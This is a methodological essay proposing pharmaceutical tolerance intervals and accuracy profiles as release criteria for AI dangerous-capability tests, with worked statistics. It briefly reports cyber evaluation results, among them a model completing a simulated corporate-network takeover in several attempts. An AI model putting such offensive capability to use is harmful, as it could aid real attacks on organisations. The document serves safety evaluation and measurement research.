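# Tolerance intervals from pharmaceutical method validation as pass criteria for dangerous-capability tests of AI systems

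## What a tolerance interval says, and why one might use it to test AI systems

A tolerance interval is a range, calculated from a sample of measurements, that should contain a stated share of further measurements from the same source. Francq, Berger and Boachie (2020), in *To tolerate or to agree*, trace the idea to papers from the 1940s, some by the statistician Abraham Wald, and note that it is popular in industry but too seldom taught. To judge a measuring method, a pharmaceutical laboratory measures samples whose content it already knows, calculates a tolerance interval for the method's future errors, and accepts the method if that interval lies inside limits fixed beforehand. A graph of this comparison is called an accuracy profile.

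Companies that build AI systems face a similar decision. Before releasing a system, they test whether it can do dangerous things, and someone then has to judge whether the scores are low enough, knowing that testing on another day would have given somewhat different scores. Tolerance intervals might help with that judgement. However, there seems to be no published case of anyone using accuracy profiles to decide whether to release an AI system, and pharmaceutical method validation differs from AI testing in ways that could make the approach unworkable.

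### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with a biological or cyber attack. This is separate from whether the system behaves as its makers intend, since a perfectly obedient system can greatly help a criminal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such tests should measure how much closer a system brings a particular person or group to a particular harmful outcome.

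The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such test. The institute, a British government body, tested the Anthropic model in April 2026. In one part of the test, the model had to find weaknesses in target systems and retrieve hidden "flags"; it succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges. The other part included a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover needs 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. The model completed the whole attack in three of its ten tries and averaged 22 steps per try.

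Publications count such tries in different ways, so this report uses four terms with fixed meanings. A task is one item of a test, such as one hidden-flag challenge. An attempt is one try at one task. A run is one pass through all the tasks and produces one overall score. A series is a group of runs done on the same day, with the same software build and the same grader. In these terms, the model made ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is a single task, although the institute also calls them runs.

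What happens after the test depends on the developer's rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger specific safeguards. The rules can be loosely worded. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed deployment of a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", and left the final determination to the chief executive and a designated officer. Whether a score is far enough from a threshold must depend partly on how much it would change if somebody ran the test again.

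### Why the same system scores differently each time

A language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random from among the likely ones, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, the developers ran each model three times on each benchmark, keeping the prompts, settings and judges identical and changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark, which had only 100 questions, had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a result from the average) of 3.1 points.

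Agents, which are systems that work through many steps with tools, tend to vary more. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) explains that an agent that takes a slightly different first step finds different information, makes different choices because of it, and may reach a completely different result. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, the best system scored 34.61, 32.74 and 40.18 on three passes through the same tasks. On a single task, an agent's result typically varied by 7 to 13 points between tries. Much of that variation averages out over a whole run, so the overall scores had standard deviations of only 0.6 to 3.9 points.

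This noise can hide differences between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning job, and found that identical runs of a typical pairing differed more than the averages of the six pairings did. They also point to a cause of variation other than random choice. When a model runs on another company's servers, the software build, load and routing can change at any time, and the user may never know. Runs made on one afternoon share those conditions and may resemble each other more than runs made a month apart, so it matters to record the series as well as the run.

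The variation has limits. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 16 models five times on the same coding problems. On average, a model either passed all five times or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

### Two decisions in a drug laboratory

Chemical measurements scatter too, and drug makers have long decided separately whether a batch is acceptable and whether the method used to test it is. One section of the US drug regulations, eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution*, covers both decisions. Before releasing a batch, the manufacturer must check in the laboratory that it meets its specification, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient, and must reject it if it does not. The manufacturer must also establish and document how accurate and reproducible its test methods are. This has to be done first, because a method that can be off by 5% in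 either direction cannot separate a tablet at 97% of its declared strength from one at 101%.

Validation means showing that a method is good enough for its purpose. The international guideline on it, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), lets a laboratory assess a method's systematic error and random scatter separately, or assess them together using a statistical interval.

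Laboratories use the interval to make a decision about the method, whereas the proposal for AI uses it to make a decision about the product. A developer would calculate an interval for the system's scores and compare it with a decision limit, the score that the system has to stay below. This comparison does not settle the laboratory's question of whether the test itself is a good instrument. That question is easy to overlook because the same runs both show how noisy the test is and supply the score on which the release depends.

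### Three intervals

Suppose a commuter has timed 20 journeys to work. The times follow a bell curve, with an average of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Three different intervals can be calculated from these numbers. The last column shows what they would be if the commuter had timed 2,000 journeys with the same average and standard deviation.

| Interval | What it should hold | 20 journeys | 2,000 journeys |
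|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval (95%) | the long-run average journey | 37.7 to 42.3 min | 39.8 to 40.2 min |
| β-expectation interval (β = 95%) | 95% of future journeys, on average | 29.3 to 50.7 min | 30.2 to 49.8 min |
| β-content interval (β = 95%, γ = 95%) | at least 95% of future journeys, with 95% confidence | 26.2 to 53.8 min | 29.9 to 50.1 min |

The confidence interval is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, here the long-run average journey time μ. If a and b are the ends of the interval and γ is the confidence level, then Pr(a ≤ μ ≤ b) = γ. The ends would change with each new sample of journeys, but μ would not. More data narrow the interval towards a single point. The interval does not forecast individual journeys, so a commuter who used it that way and allowed 43 minutes would be late on more than a quarter of days.

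The other two intervals describe individual journeys, whose times keep varying however many the commuter has timed. Let C be the share of all future results that lie between a and b. C depends on the sample because a and b do. For example, a sample of unusually similar journeys gives a narrow interval and a small C. A β-expectation tolerance interval is one for which C averages β over all the samples one might have drawn, so E(C) = β. For a single future result, this is the same as a prediction interval, Pr(a ≤ next result ≤ b) = β, because the chance that the next result lands in a given interval is C, and C averages β over samples. Francq and colleagues therefore give one formula for both.

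According to the same authors, an interval designed to contain 95% of results on average will be too narrow in nearly half of all cases. In *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Lizotte and Tahmasebi (2018) give the extreme example of a procedure whose intervals contain everything half the time and only 90% the other half, which still counts as a 95% procedure. They also stress that the guarantee covers only one further observation, so it gives no assurance that the next ten will all fall inside.

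A β-content tolerance interval deals with the unlucky samples. It contains at least a share β of future results with stated confidence γ, or Pr(C ≥ β) = γ. The price is width, as the last row of the table shows. (The Greek letters change places from one publication to the next. Lizotte and Tahmasebi, for example, write γ for the share.)

Some laboratories use the less strict version. *Prospective ICH Q2(R2)-Aligned Total-Error Validation of Label-Free Untargeted Proteomics* describes the validation of a method for measuring leftover cell proteins in biological drugs. The researchers calculated both kinds of interval but judged the method by the β-expectation interval, passing it at a given concentration if that interval lay within ±30% error.

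When there are only a few runs, estimates of the average and predictions of the next result can have very different ranges. The best system in *Accelerate Bench* has three scores, which average 35.8. If its scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run average is 26 to 45, while the 95% interval for a fourth run is 17 to 55.

All these intervals are two-sided, which suits a drug assay, where a reading that is too high is as bad as one that is too low. A commuter with a train to catch needs only an upper limit. Putting the whole 5% risk on the side of lateness lowers the upper limit for the next journey from 50.7 to 48.9 minutes. A dangerous-capability test also calls for a one-sided upper limit, because only a high score would block release. A very low score may mean that a tool broke during the test, but that is a reason to inspect the test. As Francq and colleagues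 explain, the one-sided β-content limit with β at 95% is an upper confidence limit for the 95th percentile, the score that only one run in twenty would exceed.

### A probability about scores

Suppose a developer calculates that the next run has a 95% chance of scoring below the limit. The remaining 5% is the chance of a score at or above the limit, not the risk of a disaster, and this is true whichever interval the developer uses.

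Test scores can overstate or understate the harm an AI system could do. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The AI Security Institute says its simulated networks lack the active defenders that real ones often have, which makes them easier targets. It also expects its scores would have kept rising with more computing power, so a low score from a test with limited computing power may understate what a determined attacker could do by running the system for longer.

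"The next run" also has a narrow meaning, since it refers to the same system repeating the same tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* estimates that even unlimited repetition would shrink the confidence interval for a typical model's score by only about 14%, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems the test happens to contain. Results can also change between versions of a system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten before. Perhaps the later version was better at it, but two versions with an identical success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. Either way, an interval calculated from the first version does not guarantee anything about the second.

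### Measurement science comes to AI

Researchers have wanted to treat AI tests as measuring instruments since at least 2019. That year *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo), named for the science of measurement, observed that other sciences report a mass or a length with the precision of the device, while AI researchers routinely compared two systems on a benchmark without asking whether it was precise enough to detect the difference between them. It added that changing the measuring procedure, even the instructions to the human raters, creates a new instrument. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) called for a separate profession of "model metrology" to build tests that can predict how a system performs in actual use. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries,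 included precise and repeatable measurement of AI risk, partly to reduce the need for large safety margins.

The US standards agency NIST has begun to act on this. Its publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split the variation in benchmark results into its sources. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency's 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

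Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, already recommend tolerance intervals for describing AI agents that learn by trial and error. They trained a standard algorithm 50 times on a simulated task, getting a car up a hill, and drew an interval meant to contain 90% of such agents with 95% confidence. They recommend these intervals because an average can be far from the score of any typical agent. In a larger experiment with 1,000 agents, the mean score was about −425, while most agents scored near −450 and some near −250. However, their intervals describe differences among many agents trained by one algorithm, while a release decision concerns repeated runs of one finished system. They also did not set a pass limit.

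The nearest precedent for a pass rule comes from outside AI. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (2003) describes a rule in which the analyst collects the outputs of several independent runs, calculates a β-content interval from them, and declares operation safe if the interval lies within set limits. The proposal for AI is very nearly the same, with a test score in place of the output and a decision limit in place of the set limits.

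AI capability testing still lacks the known samples that laboratory validation relies on. A chemist can add a known amount of a drug to a mixture and check how far the reading is from that amount. Nobody can prepare an AI system with a known amount of hacking ability, so repeated runs show how much the scores vary but not how far they may all be from the true value.

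## How a laboratory builds an accuracy profile

A chemist can work out a method's bias and spread by measuring a known sample many times. Bias is the gap between the average reading and the known content, and spread is usually given as the standard deviation of the readings. Laboratories used to test the two separately, and the rules still allow this. Dissatisfaction with that practice led to the accuracy profile.

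### Two checks that depend on each other

Burdick (2017) works through a typical case in *Analytical Procedures*. A laboratory takes 12 readings of a drug substance whose true value is 1,000 milligrams per gram. The readings average 998.9 and have a standard deviation of 4.3. A 90% confidence interval for the bias runs from −3.4 to 1.1, within the laboratory's limits of ±5. The 95% upper confidence limit for the standard deviation is 6.7, below the laboratory's maximum of 7, so the method passes both checks.

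Burdick considers choosing the 5 and the 7 the most difficult part of the analysis, because a method with little bias can have more spread and still be acceptable, and vice versa. In an invented example, a laboratory needs readings within 15% of the truth and allows a bias of up to 5% and a standard deviation of up to 10%. A method that reads 6% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2%, fails even though practically all its readings are within 15% of the truth. A method with a bias of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% passes, although about 18% of its readings miss by more than 15%.

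*Risk management for analytical methods based on the total error concept* (Boulanger, Dewé and colleagues, 2006) mentions the t test as a usual check on bias. In its common form, the test fails a method when the measured bias differs significantly from zero. A very precise method can therefore fail because of a trivial bias, since its readings vary so little that the test detects it. An erratic method can pass with a large bias because the scatter hides it.

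### One requirement for every reading

Someone who receives a reading from a laboratory wants it to be close to the truth, and has little reason to care whether an error came from bias or from scatter. Boulanger and colleagues therefore put the requirement on the readings. If X is a reading, μ the true content of the sample and λ the largest acceptable error, the method is good enough when

Pr(−λ < X − μ < λ) ≥ π_min,

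where π_min is the smallest acceptable share of readings inside the limits. This is the total-error approach. It needs no separate limits for bias and spread, since a method may use up its allowance on either.

The approach reached laboratories largely through a commission of the French pharmaceutical society SFSTP. *Harmonization of strategies for the validation of quantitative analytical procedures* (Hubert, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues, 2004) explains that official documents listed the properties a laboratory should check but proposed no experiments for checking them. Two earlier SFSTP commissions wrote practical guides to fill this gap. The guides were widely used but weak on what to conclude from the statistical tests and how to decide whether a method met its acceptance limits. The new commission separated the rules for diagnosing a method from the rule for accepting it, and based the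 acceptance rule on the accuracy profile.

The commission's guide has four parts. In the third, Hubert, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues (2007) explain the statistics step by step with a numerical example. In the fourth (2008), they apply the profile to real methods for checking the quality of medicines, measuring impurities, analysing biological samples and measuring nutrients.

### From known samples to a graph

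The laboratory first chooses λ and β. λ depends on what the readings are for. Boulanger and colleagues give typical values of 1% or 2% for bulk drug substances, 5% for finished medicines, 15% for biological samples and 30% for ligand-binding assays, which detect a substance by what it attaches to. β is the share of future readings that the tolerance interval should contain on average, and the laboratory sets it equal to π_min. Boulanger and colleagues use 80%, chosen to fit a routine check that requires four of every six control samples to read within 15%. The laboratory has to fix both numbers before it measures anything, because afterwards it could easily find a pair that the data happen to satisfy.

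Next, the laboratory prepares samples of known concentration across the range in which it will use the method. For measuring the strength of a finished product, the guideline from ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, gives 80% to 120% of the declared content as an example of a suitable range. The samples may be reference materials of known purity, or the laboratory can add a known amount of the substance of interest to everything else in the product, which chemists call spiking. To estimate bias, ICH suggests a design such as three concentrations with three full repeats of the procedure at each.

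Even in chemistry, a laboratory sometimes has no sample whose true value is known. Burdick gives the example of tests that measure the relative amounts of minor variants in a large-molecule drug. Often no independent method can establish the true amounts, so the laboratory can measure the spread of the readings but cannot confirm that they are right on average. ICH accepts a comparison with another, well-understood method, and in certain cases lets the laboratory infer accuracy from other properties of the procedure.

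The laboratory then measures every sample in several series, such as on different days, with different analysts or on different equipment. Readings from one day may share a slightly wrong calibration, so 12 readings taken on three days contain less information than 12 taken on twelve days. A full calculation estimates the variation within series and between series separately. The simple formula below treats all the readings as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if results vary from day to day.

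Many instruments record a signal, such as the amount of light a solution absorbs, which the laboratory converts to a concentration using a calibration curve fitted to samples of known concentration. When several curves are plausible, the laboratory can draw an accuracy profile for each and keep the curve with the best profile. *Flexibility and Applicability of β-expectation tolerance interval approach* (Bouabidi, Talbi and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates this on pharmaceutical methods for samples ranging from tablets to syrups.

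At each concentration the laboratory now has n readings X₁, …, Xₙ of a sample with true content μ. It computes the bias and the standard deviation:

bias = average of the X's − μ

s = √( sum of (Xᵢ − average)² / (n − 1) )

The tolerance limits for the error of a future reading are

bias ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n).

Here t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, evaluated at (1 + β)/2. For β = 80% that is the 90th percentile, which leaves 10% above the upper limit and 10% below the lower one. The multiplier is a little larger than the bell curve's value of 1.28 because s is an estimate. The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the future reading, and the 1/n for the uncertainty in the bias. With more readings, 1/n approaches zero but the 1 remains, so the interval never shrinks to a point. The formula assumes that the readings follow a bell curve.

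To draw the profile, the laboratory plots error, usually as a percentage, against concentration. It marks the two tolerance limits at each tested concentration, joins the upper limits with one line and the lower limits with another, and adds horizontal lines at the acceptance limits, +λ and −λ. The method is valid over the range of concentrations where both tolerance lines stay between the acceptance limits. Relative error often grows at low concentrations, and the point where the profile then crosses an acceptance limit marks the lowest concentration the method can measure reliably. The profile is only an interpolation between the tested concentrations.

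### A worked example

Boulanger and colleagues apply the simple formula to published data from a method for biological samples. The laboratory had measured each of four concentrations in three series of four readings, so n = 12 for each. They ignore the division into series so that they can use the formula, and set λ at 15% and β at 80%.

At the concentration 48.2, the bias is −2.7 and the standard deviation is 2.7. With 11 degrees of freedom, t is 1.363, and √(1 + 1/12) is 1.041. The interval therefore extends 1.363 × 2.7 × 1.041 = 3.8 on either side of −2.7. Calculated from unrounded figures, it runs from about −6.5 to 1.2. The acceptance limits are 15% of 48.2, or ±7.2, so the interval lies inside them.

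| Known concentration | Bias | Standard deviation | Tolerance interval | Interval as % of concentration | Acceptance limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | −2.1 to 2.0 | −8.3% to 7.9% | ±3.8 |
| 48.2 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −6.5 to 1.2 | −13.5% to 2.5% | ±7.2 |
| 437.8 | −9.3 | 19.7 | −37.2 to 18.6 | −8.5% to 4.2% | ±65.7 |
| 838.6 | 11.8 | 45.0 | −52.0 to 75.7 | −6.2% to 9.0% | ±125.8 |

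All four intervals lie inside their limits, so the method is valid from 25.4 to 838.6. The fifth column contains the points of the accuracy profile, which comes closest to a limit at 48.2, where it reaches −13.5%. A laboratory that used a significance test to check for zero bias would have failed the method, because the bias at 48.2 is about three and a half times its standard error, which is strong evidence that it is not zero.

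The verdict also depends on β. If the laboratory had set it at 90% instead of 80%, t would have been 1.796 and the lower limit at 48.2 would have fallen to about −7.7, below the acceptance limit of −7.2. The other three concentrations would still have passed. Assuming that straight lines between the tested concentrations are realistic, the lower line of the profile would come back inside the acceptance limits at a concentration of roughly 120, and the laboratory could claim a valid range only from that concentration upwards.

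### Good methods that fail

The tolerance interval is an indirect way of checking the total-error requirement, and for biased methods it is not quite the right one. If a method's true bias is δ and its true standard deviation is σ, the share of its readings inside the limits is

π = Φ((λ − δ)/σ) − Φ((−λ − δ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Boulanger and colleagues plot all the combinations of bias and standard deviation for which π is at least π_min. They call this the acceptance region, and its edge is a bell-shaped curve. More bias leaves less room for spread, but the first few points of bias cost very little.

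With a very large sample, the tolerance rule's acceptance region is a triangle inside the bell. The interval for β = 80% becomes δ ± 1.28σ, so the rule accepts the method only if the size of the bias plus 1.28σ is at most λ. The table, calculated from the two formulas with λ = 15%, shows the gap between the two regions.

| True bias | Largest standard deviation at which 80% of readings are within 15% | Largest standard deviation the tolerance rule accepts, given unlimited readings |
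|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 3.9% |

Boulanger and colleagues simulated a method with a bias of 5% and a standard deviation of 9.1%. About 13.6% of its readings are more than 15% too high and 1.4% are more than 15% too low. Together these make up 15% of readings, and the requirement permits 20%, so the method is valid. But the tolerance interval excludes 10% of readings at each end, which puts its upper limit at 5 + 1.28 × 9.1, or nearly 17%. This exceeds the 15% error limit, so the rule rejects the method. The rule does not take into account that very few readings miss on the low side. More data would not help, because this calculation already uses the method's true bias and standard deviation.

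The simulations covered six invented methods, four valid and two invalid, with 5,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes from 5 to 200 readings. The tolerance rule almost never accepted the invalid methods, in which only 75% of readings fell within the limits. As the number of readings grew, the rule became more likely to accept the valid methods without bias, as it should, but its chance of accepting the method just described fell towards zero.

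Boulanger and colleagues do not think this matters much in practice. With 12 readings, the tolerance rule differs very little from the alternative they prefer, and wrong rejections make some extra work for the laboratory without exposing its clients to bad methods. The problem also depends on having limits on both sides. A capability test needs only an upper limit, so there is no unused allowance at the other end. Burdick points out that with a single upper limit, checking a β-content tolerance limit is the same rule as checking a confidence limit for the share of results above that upper limit.

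### Estimating the share directly

The alternative in Boulanger and colleagues' paper is to estimate π itself. The laboratory puts its estimates of bias and standard deviation into the formula for π, using n in place of n − 1 in the standard deviation to get the maximum-likelihood estimate. It then approximates the uncertainty of this estimate and subtracts a margin to get a lower confidence limit. The method passes if that limit is above π_min. At 48.2, the estimated share is 95.9% and the 90% lower confidence limit is 90.8%, both well above the required 80%.

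They would also satisfy a requirement of 90%, which the tolerance interval fails at that concentration. The two rules give different results for the same 12 readings because of the bias of −2.7.

Boulanger and colleagues prefer the direct estimate because it gives the proportion of future readings that will be acceptable, which is what the laboratory needs to know. It also converges on the true acceptance region as the data grow. But it is not always better. Its lower limit has no exact formula, and the approximation comes from large-sample theory, while laboratories often have a dozen readings. In the simulations, the tolerance rule was more likely than the direct estimate to accept an unbiased method with 85% of its readings inside the limits.

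Burdick extends the direct approach with Bayesian statistics, which assign probability distributions to the unknown bias and standard deviation. Given the 12 readings of the drug substance, there is a 98.9% probability that at least 90% of future readings will be within the limits of ±15 milligrams per gram. This is perhaps the easiest result to explain to a manager. It depends partly on what the analyst assumed about the bias and standard deviation before seeing any data, though in this example the assumptions were deliberately vague.

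Another version judges the method against the range used to release the product. A drug maker releases a batch if the reading lies between 980 and 1,020, so Burdick calculates an upper confidence limit for the share of readings that would fall outside this range. If all the variation comes from the measuring method, the limit is 0.3%. If half of it comes from real differences between batches, the total variation is twice as large and the limit rises to 2.9%. Both limits are below the laboratory's maximum of 10%, so the method passes.

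### Asking for more confidence

The SFSTP commission recommended β-expectation intervals, which contain the stated share of readings only on average. Burdick contrasts this with Yang and Zhang, who recommended β-content intervals for the same purpose in 2015. For the drug substance, the 90% β-expectation interval runs from 990.8 to 1,006.9. The β-content interval, which contains at least 90% of readings with 90% confidence, runs from 988.5 to 1,009.3. Both fall within the acceptance limits of 985 and 1,015, so the choice of interval doesn't change the result here.

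The choice of interval can matter when a method is close to the limits. Burdick considers the β-content interval appropriate for a laboratory that wants to control its risk of passing a bad method, and calculates that 90% confidence keeps this risk at about 5%. But good methods often fail too. Burdick simulated a closely related rule, which sets a 10% maximum on the share of a method's readings outside the specification. A method with only 1% of its readings outside passed 27% of the time with 6 readings, 46% with 12 and 81% with 20. A laboratory that wants this assurance needs more readings or a much better method than the requirement suggests.

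β-content intervals are also the basis of the uncertainty profile, which *An overall uncertainty approach for the validation of analytical separation methods* proposes as a graph for deciding whether a method is valid. Part of the motive is that ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to estimate the uncertainty of their results. Jhilal, Ihssane and colleagues (2016), in *An innovative strategy based on uncertainty profile*, complain that the accuracy profile has gaps in this respect. In their procedure the laboratory calculates a β-content interval from L to U at each concentration, and converts it into an uncertainty u = (U − L)/(2t), where t comes from Student's distribution at the chosen confidence level. It then checks whether bias ± 2u stays within ±λ. The graph looks like an accuracy profile.

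Jhilal and colleagues built an accuracy profile for a ready-made culture plate for counting Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, in food. They had 28 counts at each of three levels and allowed an error of ±0.25 on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 1.8 in the count. At 90% confidence, the method passed at all three levels with β at 66.7%. With β at 80%, it failed at the highest level, and the result at the lowest level depended on the choice of approximate formula for calculating a β-content interval from data in series. One formula put the lower limit at −0.248, just inside the allowed error, and another put it at −0.254, just outside.

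Asking for more confidence widens the tolerance interval, but it increases the t used in the conversion to u by a larger factor, so u gets smaller. In Jhilal and colleagues' figures for the lowest level, u drops from 0.091 to 0.081 when the confidence rises from 90% to 95%. A laboratory that relied on bias ± 2u could therefore make a method look better by demanding more confidence. Comparing L and U directly with the acceptance limits avoids this problem, and Jhilal and colleagues drew their profiles from the tolerance limits.

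### Is it really accuracy?

Yardin (2015), writing from the French national metrology laboratory, argues in *Exactitude et intervalles statistiques en validation de méthode* that accuracy is a qualitative concept. On this view, one can call a method more or less accurate, but it is incorrect to combine trueness and precision into a number and call that the accuracy. Laboratories are calculating an interval for measurement error. This distinction does not change the arithmetic. Yardin also thinks that the β-expectation interval needs a clearer explanation and more user-friendly wording.

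The same article compares the accuracy profile with a common shortcut, the average plus or minus two standard deviations. With 12 independent readings, two standard deviations correspond to a β of about 92%. For Boulanger and colleagues' data at 48.2, the shortcut gives a lower limit of −8.1, so the method fails. A laboratory that used the shortcut out of habit would set a stricter requirement than 80%, possibly without noticing.

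ICH's terminology adds to the confusion because it uses "accuracy" for closeness to the true value and "precision" for scatter, whereas an accuracy profile combines the two. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2022) on the draft ICH guideline, a respondent from the Italian institute ISS asked for the first property to be called "trueness" and the combination "accuracy". The final guideline kept "accuracy" for closeness to the true value.

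### What the official rules require

Section 3.3.3 of the final guideline, Q2(R2), allows a laboratory to evaluate accuracy and precision together using a prediction interval, a tolerance interval, a confidence interval or another approach it can justify. The laboratory must report the result as a combined value, and should add separate figures for accuracy and precision where they help show that the method is suitable. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Advancements and knowledge gaps in ICH Q2(R2)* describes this guidance as an expansion of the earlier advice on combined assessment.

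The section prescribes no interval, β or confidence level, even though the choice of β can change the result. The method in the worked example passes with β at 80% and fails with β at 90%. The guideline mentions confidence intervals but lets the laboratory choose what quantity they estimate. A confidence interval for the average reading gives little information about individual readings. A suitable alternative, used by Boulanger and colleagues, is a confidence interval for the share of readings inside the limits. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has issued the same text as nonbinding guidance.

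Some publications offer more help with the calculations. ISO technical specification 22176 (2020) has sections on tolerance intervals and on constructing an accuracy profile. *Total Analytical Error in Validation of Analytical Procedures of Pharmaceuticals* (2023) demonstrates prediction and tolerance intervals on data from a liquid product, a drug substance and an impurity.

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, has a chapter on the subject, *〈1210〉 Statistical Tools for Procedure Validation*. According to *New USP Chapter &lt;1210&gt; Statistical Tools for Procedure Validation*, the chapter became official in May 2018 and covers accuracy, precision and the smallest amount a method can detect. It gives examples of statistical intervals but states that other methods of analysis may be just as adequate.

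USP has since proposed a revision of its main validation chapter, *〈1225〉 Validation of Compendial Procedures*, to bring it closer to Q2(R2). The draft contains more advice on combining accuracy and precision. *Proposed Revision of USP &lt;1225&gt; Published in the Pharmacopeial Forum* reports that it also has an appendix on the types of interval and what they mean, and another on setting acceptance criteria from the probability that a result falls outside the product's specification. USP accepted comments on the draft until 31 January 2026.

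## Stating the claim and the limit before testing

Before a laboratory validates an assay, it has to fix λ and β. The tester of an AI system has more to decide, because "this system scores below 50%" can mean several different things. An invented example will help to separate them. A developer has a test of 120 hacking tasks, each of which the system either solves or fails. The developer has set the decision limit L at 50% and wants to make this claim:

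*The next run of this system on these 120 tasks, with one attempt at each task and the tools and computing budget listed in the test plan, has at least a 95% probability of scoring below 50%.*

The claim is Pr(S < L) ≥ 95%, where S is the score of the next run and L is the limit, 50%. Solving 60 tasks would give exactly 50%, so the system has to solve 59 or fewer to score below the limit. The developer could have worded almost every part of this claim differently, and the wording can change whether a system passes.

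### These tasks or all tasks like them

An attacker will not restrict the system to these 120 tasks, so the developer might prefer to make a claim about hacking tasks in general. In the NIST report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues call performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

Suppose a test has n tasks and the tester runs it k times. The average score can miss the benchmark accuracy only because of luck on individual attempts. It can also miss the generalized accuracy because these n tasks happen to be easier or harder than the population they came from. In a simplified model with independent attempts, the squared standard errors are

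benchmark accuracy: w/(nk)

generalized accuracy: b/n + w/(nk).

Here p is the system's chance of solving a given task, w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and b is the variance of p between tasks. More runs per task shrink w/(nk) towards zero but do not change b/n.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the invented system always solves the same 49 of the 120 tasks and always fails the other 71. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 40.8%, so every run will score below 50%. But if the 120 tasks are a random sample of hacking tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the generalized accuracy runs from about 32% to 50%, and a thousand more runs on the same tasks would not narrow it.

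NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes the same effect in real data from 22 language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

A common shortcut for the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but makes those for benchmark accuracy too wide. A tester who used it for a claim about fixed tasks could fail a system that should have passed. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These models narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy further but require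 more assumptions about the data.

Generalized accuracy is closer to what the developer wants to know. But it has a clear meaning only if the tasks are a fair sample of some population, and nobody has a list of all hacking tasks to sample from. The invented claim therefore covers only the 120 tasks. Repeated runs can support such a claim directly, but whoever chooses L has to explain why solving half of these particular tasks would be worrying.

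### The next run or the long-run average

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities and illustrates it with invented results. In one example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, a tester decides before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting.

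Suppose both illustrations described the same test. The long-run average would be comfortably below the limit, since even the top of the confidence interval is only 52.5%. A claim about the next run would fail. Using the one-sided version of the tolerance formula, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the upper 95% limit for the next run is

47.3 + 1.833 × 8.2 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 63%.

The model's best run scored 68.8%, so this is not a remote possibility.

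There is a good argument for making the claim about the average score. Nobody will attack a network by running the test, so luck in a single run has no direct connection to harm, and the average describes the system better. The main argument for making the claim about the next run is that an outsider can check it. A government tester can repeat the run and see whether the score is below 50%, whereas nobody observes a long-run average. One score above the limit wouldn't refute a 95% claim, but several in a short series would make it hard to believe.

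The choice also affects whether noise in the test counts against the developer. If the claim is about the next run, a system whose scores vary a lot is less likely to pass than one with the same average and steadier scores, even though it may be no more dangerous. The developer can respond by making the test longer.

### One attempt or the best of several

Someone who fails to break into a network can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 83%.

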